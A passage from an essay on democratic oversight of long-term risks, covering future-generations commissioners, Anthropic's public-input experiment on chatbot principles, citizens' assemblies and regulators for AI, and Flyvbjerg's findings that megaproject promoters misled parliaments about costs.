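More immediately, living politicians can abolish the institution. Israel appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one term. Hungary created a similar office in 2008 and reduced it to a deputy ombudsman a few years later. The Welsh commissioner's office, which opened in 2016, has lasted longer, perhaps because the commissioner can advise public bodies but can't overrule them. An office with the power to stop a dangerous project would make more enemies.

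### Public control of AI

Democratic control of AI could mean letting citizens write the rules a system follows. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The public's principles and the company's own overlapped by about half. The participants could influence how the model behaved, but they had no vote on whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one, and the company was free to ignore their answers.

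Public ownership would go further, since voters could replace the people in charge. But governments already own all the world's nuclear warheads, and American voters know little about how their president would use them. A government that owned the most powerful AI would also find it easier to govern without its citizens' consent.

Dividing the decision would probably be safer. A citizens' assembly could advise on how much risk is worth taking for which benefits, since that is a question of values. The legislature could write the limit into law, and an independent regulator with technical staff could test whether an AI system stays within it. Citizens would then be advising on a question where they have as much authority as anyone, and they would not have to evaluate a training run.

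### Organised power

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, has spent much of his career studying what happens to public discussion when powerful groups dislike the result. In *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003), Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter examined several hundred bridges, tunnels, railways and other huge projects, and found that promoters systematically misinformed parliaments, the public and the media by underestimating costs and overestimating revenues. The Channel tunnel, for example, cost 80% more to build than forecast and earned less than half the expected revenue.

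They blame both inadequate deliberation about risk and a lack of accountability. Deliberation works well if the participants are honest and willing to change their minds, but promoters with billions at stake have good reason to be neither. An assembly on AI would face the same difficulty, because the companies that build the most advanced systems also hold most of the evidence about them, and citizens can't discuss test results they have never seen.

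The objection is serious, and the experience of both the French and Irish assemblies supports it. Irish farmers could lose the argument in the assembly and still win it later in parliament. Assemblies may still be useful, but they need some power behind them. A law could let an assembly demand documents and question executives under oath, and require the government to answer each recommendation in public. The law could also make companies pay for the harm they cause, so that an over-optimistic forecast would cost them money.

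Organised citizens can also supply some of the power. The promoters of two Scandinavian crossings, the Øresund and Great Belt links, at first tried to ignore or play down environmental questions. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, environmental groups and public protest forced them to put those questions on the agenda.
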